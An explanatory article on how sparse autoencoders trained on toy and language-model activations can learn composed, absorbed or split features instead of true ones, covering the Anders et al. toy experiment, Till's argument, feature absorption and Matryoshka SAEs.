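# Sparse autoencoders that learn composed features instead of true ones in toy models

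## Sparse autoencoders and the worry about combined features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to break a larger network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In March 2024, Anders, Neo, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reported in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that SAEs trained on a tiny network with four known features had learned pairs of those features instead of the features themselves. Readers disputed what counted as a true feature in that experiment, and Anders conceded part of the point. The worry behind the post still matters to anyone who interprets a single SAE unit, because the unit may blend several concepts, and a concept that the network uses may have no unit of its own.

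Researchers at the AI company Anthropic routinely read such meanings. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe searching transcripts of worrying model behaviour for active SAE units, such as those for distress or awareness of being evaluated, and then using those units as probes on other transcripts. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* also used SAE features as one of its practical tools.

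### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. The list at one point in the network is a vector in a space with one dimension per number. Many interpretability researchers work on the hypothesis that a network represents a feature, meaning some property of the input such as "this is French", by a direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) writes the activation vector as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁, W₂ and so on are the directions of the features and x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts in which they are present. In a familiar example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

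Individual neurons often carry more than one feature, which makes the features hard to read off. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, because a feature that is present makes every feature with an overlapping direction look slightly present too. If each feature occurs only rarely, there is little interference because overlapping features are seldom present together.

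### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector h, expands it into a longer vector f, and rebuilds h from f:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is a latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. The encoder, W_e and b_e, determines when a latent fires. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent's activation is either zero or positive. In the decoder, W_d and b_d, the matrix W_d has one column per latent. A latent that fires adds its column, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction ĥ. When researchers say that an SAE has "found a feature", they usually mean one of these columns.

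Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In the version that Anders and colleagues used, the loss for one activation vector is

‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖² + λ‖f‖₁

and training minimises its average over many vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, divided by the squared length of h so that the score does not depend on the size of the network under study. The second is the L1 penalty: the sum of all latent activations, times a coefficient λ that the experimenter chooses. The penalty stands in for what researchers want to keep low, the number of latents active at once (L0), which changes in jumps and so gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.

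If the length of a decoder column doubles and the activation of its latent halves, the reconstruction stays the same but that latent's penalty falls by half. Repeating this change would drive the penalty towards zero without making the code any sparser. To prevent this, Anders and colleagues rescaled every decoder column to length 1 after each training step.

With the lengths fixed, the penalty can be lower for one set of directions than for another. Suppose two features are at right angles, never occur together, and each have size a when present. If each has its own latent, the activations sum to a. Rotating both decoder columns by 45 degrees puts one feature midway between them, so rebuilding it takes two latents at a/√2 each, a total of about 1.41a. The other feature would need a negative amount of one latent, which the ReLU rules out, so the SAE cannot rebuild it exactly without help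 from the biases. The aligned solution therefore has a lower loss overall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the intuitive reason why sparsity can turn an arbitrary set of axes into candidate features, since most rotations destroy the sparsity when examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time. The classical theorems behind the intuition assume a fixed dictionary of directions and a correct model of the data, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary, and nobody knows the right model for language.

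### Toy models with known features

In a language model there is no answer key against which to check a decoder column. Toy models supply one. The network that Anders and colleagues studied is the "ReLU output model" of Elhage and colleagues. Its input x is a synthetic list of feature amounts, which a matrix W squeezes into a shorter vector and then tries to restore:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. An experimenter can train an SAE on h alone and then compare its decoder columns with the columns of W.

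The model also shows how superposition works. Suppose the network stores two features as an antipodal pair, two arrows of length 1 pointing in opposite directions. When only the first feature is present, at size 1, the readout is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. One dimension can therefore carry two features without error, as long as they do not occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on dense features stored only as many features as they had dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones, at first in antipodal pairs.

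Early evidence from synthetic data was encouraging. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, generated activations directly by adding up random directions, without a toy network. They used 512 true features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. Sparsity can make it possible to work out the amounts of 512 features from 256 numbers, which is impossible in general. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives a small example in which three features fit into a plane if only one is ever present at a time, because each then occupies its own ray from the origin.

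Sharkey and colleagues measured recovery by finding the decoder column closest in direction to each true feature and averaging those similarities. With λ between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, the SAEs recovered the features almost completely at widths from one to eight times the number of true features. Other researchers reproduced the toy result, including in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. On a language model with 31 million parameters, the diagnostics differed enough from those in the toy model that Sharkey and colleagues could not tell whether they had found the right features.

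An average over 512 features can also hide problems with a few of them. Anders raised this in the comments on the 2024 post, asking whether anyone had studied features that almost always occur together. The 2022 report had anticipated that an SAE with too few latents would learn either combinations of correlated features or only the most common features. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* favoured the second possibility, that a narrow SAE learns true features in descending order of frequency.

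### Till's argument

In February 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the training objective rewards combining features, and that combinations can appear even when the SAE has as many latents as there are features. Till's working definition of a true feature has three parts. It is a direction in activation space that encodes one reasonably clear quantity, such as the model's confidence that some concept is relevant. It plays a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the output in an understandable way. It is also atomic, meaning that the sum of two true features need not be a true feature, even if it meets the first two conditions. The dispute is about the third part, because a blend of "red" and "triangle" can satisfy the other two.

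Till's example has three true features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, the SAE would learn one latent per feature. Till described another possible result, in which it learns one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for the two together, leaving none for feature 3. An investigator who looked at what makes the combined latent fire might well find a sensible description and never suspect that it represents two features.

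The combined latent reduces the loss through the L1 term. Suppose features 1 and 2 are at right angles and both present at size a. Two separate latents need a total activation of 2a. A single latent whose column points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2·a, about 29 percent less. For unequal sizes a and b, separate latents need a + b, while a single latent aligned with their sum needs √(a² + b²), which is always smaller. The earlier example had the same geometry, but separate latents needed less activation there. The result reverses here because the features now occur together.

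The blend lowers the sparsity penalty but leaves out feature 3, and Till treats the resulting error as the most obvious objection. If all sizes are 1, the error is plain squared error, and we ignore the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes in every activation, the blend lowers the loss by 0.59λ each time the pair appears and raises it by 1 − λ each time feature 3 appears. At λ = 0.1, the blend gives a lower total loss once the pair appears about fifteen times as often as feature 3. Ratios like that are probably common in language, where, as Anders and colleagues note, the frequencies of features differ enormously.

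A commenter on Till's post raised a problem with the encoder by asking for actual biases. The latents for features 1 and 2 must be inactive when both features are present, and the pair's latent must be inactive when only one is. This is simple if the features always have size 1 when present. The latent for feature 1 computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the latent for feature 2 computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the pair's latent activates when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. If the sizes vary, a single threshold no longer separates a strong feature 1 on its own from a weak pair. Till's three-latent arrangement therefore works best for features that occur together at steady strengths, which is a narrower condition than frequent co-occurrence.

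### A weaker penalty or a wider SAE

Lowering λ does protect rare features. At λ = 0.01, the same estimate puts the break-even ratio at about 170. Till objected that a weak penalty also removes the pressure towards sparse codes, and with it the reason to expect clean latents. He doubted that any setting avoided both faults. A low λ also leaves an incentive to blend features, because using a spare latent for a common pair still lowers the loss at any λ above zero. Too much sparsity can cause mixing as well. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later proved for a two-feature case that an SAE limited to one active latent mixes features that sometimes occur together.

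The other response is to add latents. In Till's example, a fourth latent would presumably learn feature 3, as long as features 1 and 2 keep their fixed proportions. If the proportions vary, the SAE may use the fourth latent for a second blend, with more of feature 1 and less of feature 2, and still miss feature 3. In an SAE wide enough to hold everything, the true features would be hard to find among blends with barely different meanings. One commenter was less troubled, arguing that splitting features too finely is better than splitting them too coarsely, because researchers can still trace a network's computations through pieces smaller than necessary. Till replied that rare features might still be missing.

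### "The" in mathematical prose

Till thought the effect was already visible in published results. Bricken and colleagues had trained SAEs of increasing width on one small language model and found that latents came in clusters, which gained more latents as the width grew. They called this feature splitting. The SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. The narrowest SAE also had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and the SAE with 16,384 latents had more specialised versions of it. The version for machine learning made words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to come next, and the version for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

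Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network has a large, idealised set of very specific features, packed tightly together, and that a narrow SAE returns a coarse summary of them. Till suggested that the network might instead have separate features for the word "the", mathematical prose and physics writing, at nearly right angles, and that the SAE learns their sums. The latents would then cluster because sums that share a feature point in similar directions. "The + mathematics" and "the + physics" share one of two equal parts, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 (the measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). If the first splits into "the + mathematics + topology" and "the + mathematics + algebra", the similarity between the new latents is 0.67. A narrow SAE would learn the shorter sum because it occurs most often, and a wider one would have room for the rarer,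 longer sums.

The 2023 observations fit both accounts. A latent that contains a topology direction should promote "quotient" whether topology is one of several combined features or part of a single indivisible one. Till proposed a more direct check: testing whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is approximately the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose, and whether the same pattern holds across many groups of latents. Researchers have since studied splitting more closely, along with a related fault called feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

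### A penalty on overlapping directions

To recover the individual features, Till proposed adding a third term to the loss, the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between every pair of decoder columns. In the three-feature example, the true features are at right angles, so their penalty is 0. The set with the blended feature has a penalty of about 1.41, because the blended column lies at 45 degrees to each of the two features it combines. The penalty has to act on the decoder. A commenter pointed out that the encoder directions in a solution with a blended feature can already be far apart, and Till agreed but replied that the decoder columns would not be.

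The proposal assumes that true features are close to perpendicular. Till suggested testing this by training SAEs with and without the penalty on the same network. Much worse reconstruction with the penalty would be evidence against the assumption, and newly discovered features would be evidence for it. Too strong a penalty could push apart true features that lie close together. The penalty would also take a lot of computation, since 100,000 latents make about five billion pairs. Readers suggested comparing each latent only with its nearest neighbours.

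One of them ran a quick trial with a variant of the penalty, on an SAE with 8,192 latents and a one-layer model. The penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828, with L0 at about 17 without it and 18 with it. The loss in reconstruction was small in that case, but the trial did not establish whether the latents had come any closer to true features. Another reader found that the decoder columns of an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small were much less perpendicular than random directions. Blended features would produce this result, but so would tightly packed true features.

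Later researchers took up the same idea. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes OrtSAE, a 2025 method by Korznikov and colleagues that penalises high similarity within chunks of the decoder and so avoids comparing every pair. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports SAEs trained on a language model with a penalty on squared overlaps. Anders and colleagues had tried Till's remedy much earlier in their two-dimensional toy model, where it did not help.

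## The toy experiment and what explains its result

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, by Anders and colleagues, bases its data on an example from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which every input is a coloured shape, such as a green circle or a red triangle. In the paper, each input is a list of four numbers, [x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂], where the x entries stand for two colours and the y entries for two shapes. Exactly one x and one y are above zero. The four possible pairs are equally likely, and the active entries are distributed evenly between 0 and 1. The four entries are the true features, and a latent that stands for a pair of them is a composed feature.

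### Four features in a plane

The toy network compressed these four numbers into two hidden dimensions. After training on 10,000 batches of 1,000 inputs, it stored x₁ and x₂ as one antipodal pair and y₁ and y₂ as another, at right angles to the first. This surprised the team, because each feature is present in half of all inputs, and Elhage and colleagues' networks had stored extra features only when features were sparse. The toy network could store extra features without sparsity because x₁ and x₂ never occur together.

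A hidden vector is therefore a point on a plane. The feature x₁ points right, x₂ left, y₁ up and y₂ down. An input with x₁ and y₁ lies in the upper right quarter, and on the diagonal if the two have the same size. An SAE's decoder columns lie along the axes if it has learned the true features, and along the diagonals if it has learned pairs.

Anders and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on these points. They tried every combination of five learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³, and five values of λ (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1). They trained each SAE on 1.28 × 10⁸ hidden vectors, in 125,000 batches. An SAE of this size has only 22 weights and biases, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the results. The code is in a public GitHub repository named superposition-geometry-toys.

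### What the SAEs learned

In one version of the data, the x and the y in an input always had the same size, so every point lay on a diagonal. The team showed five SAEs trained with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.3. All five had latents that pointed between the axes, and only one had learned any true features. Changing the learning rate or λ did not reliably fix this.

In another version, the two sizes were independent, so the points filled a square. Exact diagonals were rare in the data, yet almost every SAE learned clean diagonal directions. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the true features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss by learning pairs instead.

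Anders and colleagues anticipated the objection that if no feature ever occurs alone, pairs are the natural unit of the data. They therefore let some inputs contain a single feature, 75 percent of them in the published version, so each feature occurred alone in 18.75 percent of inputs and each pair in 6.25 percent. On pure pairs, the SAE with the lowest loss at a given setting had never found the true features. It now found them at some settings but not others, with no robust trend in the learning rate or λ.

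### What the penalty costs on the axes and on the diagonals

The post attributes the composed features to the L1 penalty. We can test this with a short calculation that is not in the post but follows from its setup. The calculation assumes that reconstruction is perfect, the network's feature directions are at right angles to each other, and both these directions and the four decoder columns have length 1. An SAE can then rebuild every point exactly from either the true or the composed directions, so only the penalty differs between them.

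On the axes, a point with sizes x and y needs a total activation of x + y. On the diagonals it needs (x + y)/√2 from one latent and |x − y|/√2 from another, which add up to √2 times the larger of the two sizes. Averaging over sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives these costs, before multiplication by λ:

| Inputs | Axes (true features) | Diagonals (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, equal sizes | 1 | 0.707 |
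| Pairs, independent sizes | 1 | 0.943 |
| Single features | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs of independent sizes | 0.625 | 0.766 |

For pure pairs, the calculation supports the post, since the diagonals incur a lower penalty in both versions. When the sizes are independent, the difference is only 0.057λ per input, or about 0.0006 at λ = 0.01, which may be why the few SAEs with true features appeared at weak penalties.

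The penalty favours the true features over the composed ones when enough inputs contain a single feature. If feature sizes are independent, the switch happens at about 22 percent of inputs. The post also attributes the misses at 75 percent to the penalty, but poor optimisation is a likelier cause, because the true features have a much lower penalty at that level. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a related proof that when nearly every input contains one feature, the true directions are an optimal solution, provided that the SAE has enough latents and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Antipodal storage meets that last condition.

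Strong penalties also shrink activations, because an SAE can lower its total loss by trading some reconstruction error for a smaller penalty. The table doesn't account for this. For a single feature of size r, the best activation on the axes is r(1 − λr/2), so at λ = 1 a feature of size 1 is reconstructed at half its size. If the encoder produced the best activations for each input, the total loss would be λr − λ²r²/4 on the axes and 1.41λr − λ²r²/2 on the diagonals. The axes still give a lower loss for single features at every λ the team tried, so shrinkage is unlikely to explain the misses either.

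The result for independent sizes also depends on the sizes being spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the post does not discuss. If small sizes were common and large ones rare, following an exponential distribution, the L1 penalty would be about 6 percent higher for the diagonals than for the axes, even with no single-feature inputs. The bell curve lies exactly between these two cases. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ₁-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) notes that when the amounts follow a bell curve and are never zero, every set of perpendicular directions has the same L1 penalty. The experiment therefore shows that an L1 penalty can favour pairs of independent features, but not that it generally does.

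### Whether the data contain the true features

In the comments, Ali Shehper objected that the SAE trains only on hidden vectors, which don't reveal which features the experimenter chose, because a different choice could have produced the same data. An SAE that found four antipodal directions seemed like a success to Shehper, whichever way they pointed.

The objection is correct when the sizes are equal. Four features along the diagonals, occurring one at a time, would produce the same points. The diagonals are also the better description by the standards of sparse coding, because each input then has one active feature instead of two. Anders and colleagues had called this dataset contrived and acknowledged that pairs were probably its more natural basis.

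A commenter whom Anders addressed as Lawrence argued that the data in both versions favour the diagonals, both because the L1 penalty for equal sizes is lower there by a factor of √2 and because the diagonals are the data's principal components. Principal components are the directions along which the points vary most.

The argument from loss holds up, but the one from principal components does not. In both versions, x₁ is as likely as x₂ whatever the y entry is, so the horizontal and vertical positions are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of 1/3. The points therefore have the same variance in every direction, and principal component analysis cannot single one out. The corners of a square are farther from the centre than the sides are, but few points lie near them, so the variance along the diagonals is no higher.

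Anders accepted Lawrence's critique. He wrote that the real features of the equal-size data were "not the ones that I wanted them to be", so an SAE that learned the diagonals was not really learning composed features. He wished he had gone straight to the data with independent sizes. He also accepted the principal-component explanation for that dataset, though the geometry doesn't require conceding that much.

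When the sizes are independent, Shehper's objection fails because the data form a square whose sides are parallel to the true features. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses nearly the same data to illustrate a family of methods for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. These methods find the directions along which the data are least like a bell curve, since a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals are. One measure of this is kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and negative for flatter distributions. For the square it is −1.2 along the axes and −0.6 along the diagonals, so a method that maximises its absolute value would find the axes. It would return two lines, and cutting each at zero would give the four features.

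On the same data, the L1 penalty favors mixtures of the original features. The penalty is low when most activations are near zero and a few are large. A uniformly distributed variable doesn't have this shape, but mixing two of them gives a triangular distribution with more values near zero, so the mixture has a lower penalty than the original variables. Shehper had also suggested that no extra term in the loss could recover the original features. That is true for the equal-size data, but a different objective could recover them for the square.

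Shehper doubted that the rotation did much harm, because the SAEs had still found four directions, whereas Till had worried about features that an SAE misses. Anders agreed that this was promising. In the toy data, adding half of one blend to half of another gives back an original feature. But he expected language models to have one latent for "the" in context A, another for "the" in context B, and no obvious way to recover "the" from them. Till added that a test for missing features would need data in which some features are much rarer than others.

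### SAEs that missed their own optimum

Till noticed a different problem, which was that many of the SAEs had failed to optimize their own objective. For inputs of equal size, the best solution points exactly along the diagonals, whatever the value of λ, but very few of the SAEs came close to it. His own post had been about an objective whose best solution is the wrong answer. Anders replied that he couldn't explain the result. The directions the SAEs had learned could describe all the data, he said, but seemed to be optimal for neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty.

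The post notes that the SAEs learned pairs more cleanly when sizes were independent, although exact pairs were then less prominent in the data. The penalties in the table would suggest the opposite result, because the diagonals' advantage is about five times as large when sizes are equal (0.293λ against 0.057λ). The difference must therefore come largely from how training went.

Till suspected that the SAEs were stuck in local minima because they had so few parameters. At a local minimum, no small change improves the solution, although a better one exists. Anders reported preliminary signs that larger SAEs with more features to find got stuck less often. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) later worked out a case of this kind in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features,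 with a decoder column halfway between them, and the other never fires. The reconstruction error is 1 although 0 is possible, but small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, do not reduce it. Unlike the SAE in the toy experiment, theirs allows only one active latent at a time and has no L1 penalty. The example still shows that a latent can look like a composed feature because training got stuck, even when the loss does not reward composition.

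Something similar may have happened with 75 percent single-feature inputs. If all four decoder columns turned together from the diagonals towards the axes, the mean loss would fall throughout. An SAE with four well-spaced columns should therefore have moved to the true features, and the SAEs that missed them more likely got stuck in an uneven arrangement, such as two latents sharing a direction. One could check this with the public code by starting an SAE on the axes, training it at the same λ, and seeing whether it ends with a lower loss than the SAEs that missed.

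Failures to find the expected solution also occur in larger models. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the criterion for merging two features. The decoder column closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the true features. Training for twice as long at one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia cautions that these results do not prove that the SAEs missed the optimum of their own loss, because the theory he compares them with covers only two features and an idealised encoder. The comparison is much easier for the toy data of Anders and colleagues,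 so the failures there are clearer evidence of poor optimisation.

### The penalties on overlapping directions

Anders and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty that Till had proposed to keep decoder columns apart. One added the average cosine similarity between pairs of columns to the loss, but the SAEs still found the same diagonal solutions. Rotating all the columns by 45 degrees, from the axes to the diagonals, doesn't change the angles between them, so it doesn't change this penalty.

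The other version, closer to Till's proposal, used absolute values. Some SAEs again learned the diagonals, and in others two latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there. The post explains why with an example in which two columns point right and the other two point up and down. Each collapsed column has absolute similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, a total of 1. To reach the empty direction on the left, it has to turn through 45 degrees, where each similarity is 0.71 and the total is 2.12. The penalty rises as soon as the column starts to turn, so it stays where it is.

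Completing the column's move would not reduce this penalty either. The absolute value treats opposite columns as identical, so the sum over all pairs is 2 for the axes, the diagonals and the collapsed set. The signed version does penalise the collapse, with a sum of 0 compared with −2 for the other two. Till's remedy was meant for an SAE that learns a blend alongside its ingredients, where the blend overlaps with them. Here the blends replace the ingredients entirely, and the network stores its features as opposites, which the absolute penalty discourages. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the remedy in other settings, as Anders and colleagues said.

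### Two features per set

Two sets of two features are also a special case, as the post acknowledges. With n features in each set, there are 2n features and n² pairs. Both numbers are 4 when n is 2, so an SAE with four latents can represent either every feature or every pair. With ten features per set, there would be 20 features and 100 pairs, and each pair would occur in only 1 percent of inputs. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features as pairs became rarer, except perhaps where two particular features nearly always occur together. After trying other datasets for a month, Anders wrote in the comments that he no longer thought two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

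## Absorption and splitting when features occur together

Later toy experiments replaced the two sets of mutually exclusive features with a hierarchy, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. Language has many such pairs. For example, every dog is an animal, and the word "short" always starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that hierarchies lead SAEs to learn a particular kind of composed feature. It showed this first in a toy model and then in SAEs trained on language models.

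### A parent latent with exceptions

Chanin and colleagues used toy data with four true features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions, each of size 1 when present. Feature 0 occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the other three in 5 percent each. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and it recovered all four features when they occurred independently. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, while keeping it in 5 percent of all inputs.

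The latents for features 2 and 3 still matched their features. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder column but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 fired when feature 1 was present, but its decoder column now pointed along the sum of features 0 and 1. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption, because the latent for the child (feature 1) has absorbed the direction of the parent (feature 0).

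The L1 penalty is again the reason the autoencoder learns a combined latent. When both features are present, this latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, whereas separate latents need a total of 2. After training, it fired at 1.42. Averaged over all inputs, the combined latent reduces the penalty from these two features by about a tenth, from 0.30λ to 0.27λ.

That gain comes with no increase in reconstruction error. The child never appears alone, so the SAE can rebuild every input exactly without giving the child its own column. Any λ above zero therefore favors absorption, and Chanin and colleagues used a λ of only 0.00003. In Till's example, by contrast, the blend replaced a rare feature, so it lowered the total loss only if λ was large enough.

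They also proved that the loss falls steadily from the clean solution to the absorbed one. Suppose the child's column takes on a share δ of the parent's direction, and the parent's encoder subtracts the same share of the child's direction. Reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1, while the penalty on an input with both features falls from 2 to 1. The proof lets the child's column grow longer, but the conclusion also holds if its length stays at 1, because the penalty is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41. Training can therefore reach absorption without the loss ever having to rise, unlike in the 2024 experiment, where SAEs got stuck before reaching their optimum.

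Shehper's objection to the 2024 data applies to this toy model too. When every size is exactly 1, "feature 0 without feature 1" and "both together" describe the inputs as well as the experimenters' own features do. Chanin and colleagues also ran a version in which the size of feature 0, the parent, varied, so that the two features were separate quantities in the data. Absorption became partial in this version. With both features at size 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's fired at 0.22, as a small correction. When the parent's size fell to 0.75, its latent stopped firing.

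The effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When 5 percent of the child's appearances were without the parent, the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. The effect also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and instead keeps only the largest activations in each batch of inputs, up to a fixed average number per input. Merging two features in one latent leaves room within that limit for another feature.

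### The letter S and the word "short"

In a language model, the question of which description is right is partly practical, because researchers can test which directions the model uses. Chanin and colleagues chose a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that included a few solved examples, and trained linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to labelled activations, to find the direction for each letter. They then compared the probes with SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

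One of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents, had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every S word and nothing else. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a different latent fired, which responds to variants of "short".

The column of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of that direction as the main latent would have. Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter dropped. The effect was more than 6 for the "short" latent and well below 0.5 for every other latent. When they removed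 the S direction from the "short" latent's column before setting the latent to zero, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore getting the letter from the parent's direction inside the child's latent.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. They also found it in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires that the main latents not activate at all and that a single other latent dominate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another position in the text. However, absorption is especially easy to find in spelling, since each word always has the same first letter. The rates for letters may not carry over to concepts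 such as deception, where the hierarchy is looser.

### Splitting that does no harm

A feature can also split without absorption. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Someone looking for "starts with L" can use both latents and miss little. The researchers detected such splits by training a small classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. For L, the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and later ones added less than 0.01 each. Absorption instead produces a general latent with many unrelated exceptions, each covered by a latent that appears to be about something else.

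Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues were more concerned about splitting. Their 2025 paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Even if the specific latents are clear, the SAE has no single latent for the general concept, which the language model may use.

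### A pair among independent features

*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post from the group behind the absorption paper, gives a clearer example of a composed feature than the 2024 experiment. The data have four orthogonal features, each present independently in 20 percent of inputs. Of the SAE's eight latents, four each learned one feature, two were dead and one was a duplicate. The eighth represented features 0 and 1 together, and fired in place of their separate latents when both were present.

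Shehper's objection is weak here. Each feature occurs alone in about 10 percent of inputs, while each pair, with or without other features, occurs in only 4 percent. The four features account for every combination, so adding the pair to the description of the data only shortens the code. Features 0 and 1 occurred together no more often than any other pair. This supports Till's claim that a spare latent can go to a combination even when the SAE has room for every feature. A second latent, for features 2 and 3, would have lowered the penalty further, but the SAE left the other spare latents unused. As in the 2024 experiment, composition lowered the loss, but training did not find the lowest loss available.

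### Tied weights

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to use different directions. The parent's encoder has to subtract the child, while the parent's decoder column doesn't include the child. A tied SAE can't do this because it uses the same directions for both. In the toy model with eight latents, a tied SAE learned the four features and left the other four latents dead. A tied SAE also recovered a parent with two children.

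Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, however, still showed something like absorption. *Broken Latents* suggests a likely reason is that the SAEs were too narrow, since an SAE for a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features. In a toy model with 20 features, a tied SAE with five latents recovered the five features that mattered most for reconstruction, as long as all the features were independent. *Broken Latents* then made feature 12, which had no latent, occur whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The latents for features 5 and 7 each took on some of feature 12 and a negative amount of the other feature.

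These mixed columns were at right angles. If each contains its own feature, a share a of feature 12 and −b of the other's feature, their dot product is a² − 2b, which is zero when b = a²/2. Till's penalty on overlapping columns would therefore not have separated them. An extra penalty on weak activations cleaned up the toy latents, because the mixed ones fired weakly when feature 12 was present alone. In a variant where the shared parent was the most important feature, the cleaned-up SAE had no latent for it. The group had not got the method to work well on language models, where they suspected that weak and strong activations overlap too much to separate.

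### Nested SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE tries to reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries of increasing width. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is outside it. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest group loses the letter information and its reconstruction error rises. The nested losses therefore penalize absorption, while the ordinary loss does not.

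With an average of 40 active latents, the results on the first-letter task were as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50 percent longer. Absorption drops substantially for a small loss in reconstruction, and *HiPACE* (2026) notes that Matryoshka variants also performed best at moderate L0 in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. A newer proposal, *C²R* (2026), adds a penalty based on statistics from a whole batch so that the SAE chooses latents more consistently across inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

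The Matryoshka design relies on a small SAE learning clean parents when it has no room for the children. *Broken Latents* tests this with an SAE that has a single latent. The parent occurs in 30 percent of inputs, and each of its two children occurs in 40 percent of those. The latent learned the parent with some of both children mixed in. Minimising the error should produce this mixture, because if a latent fires by the same amount whenever the parent is present, its best column points along the average of those inputs, which is the parent plus 0.4 of each child.

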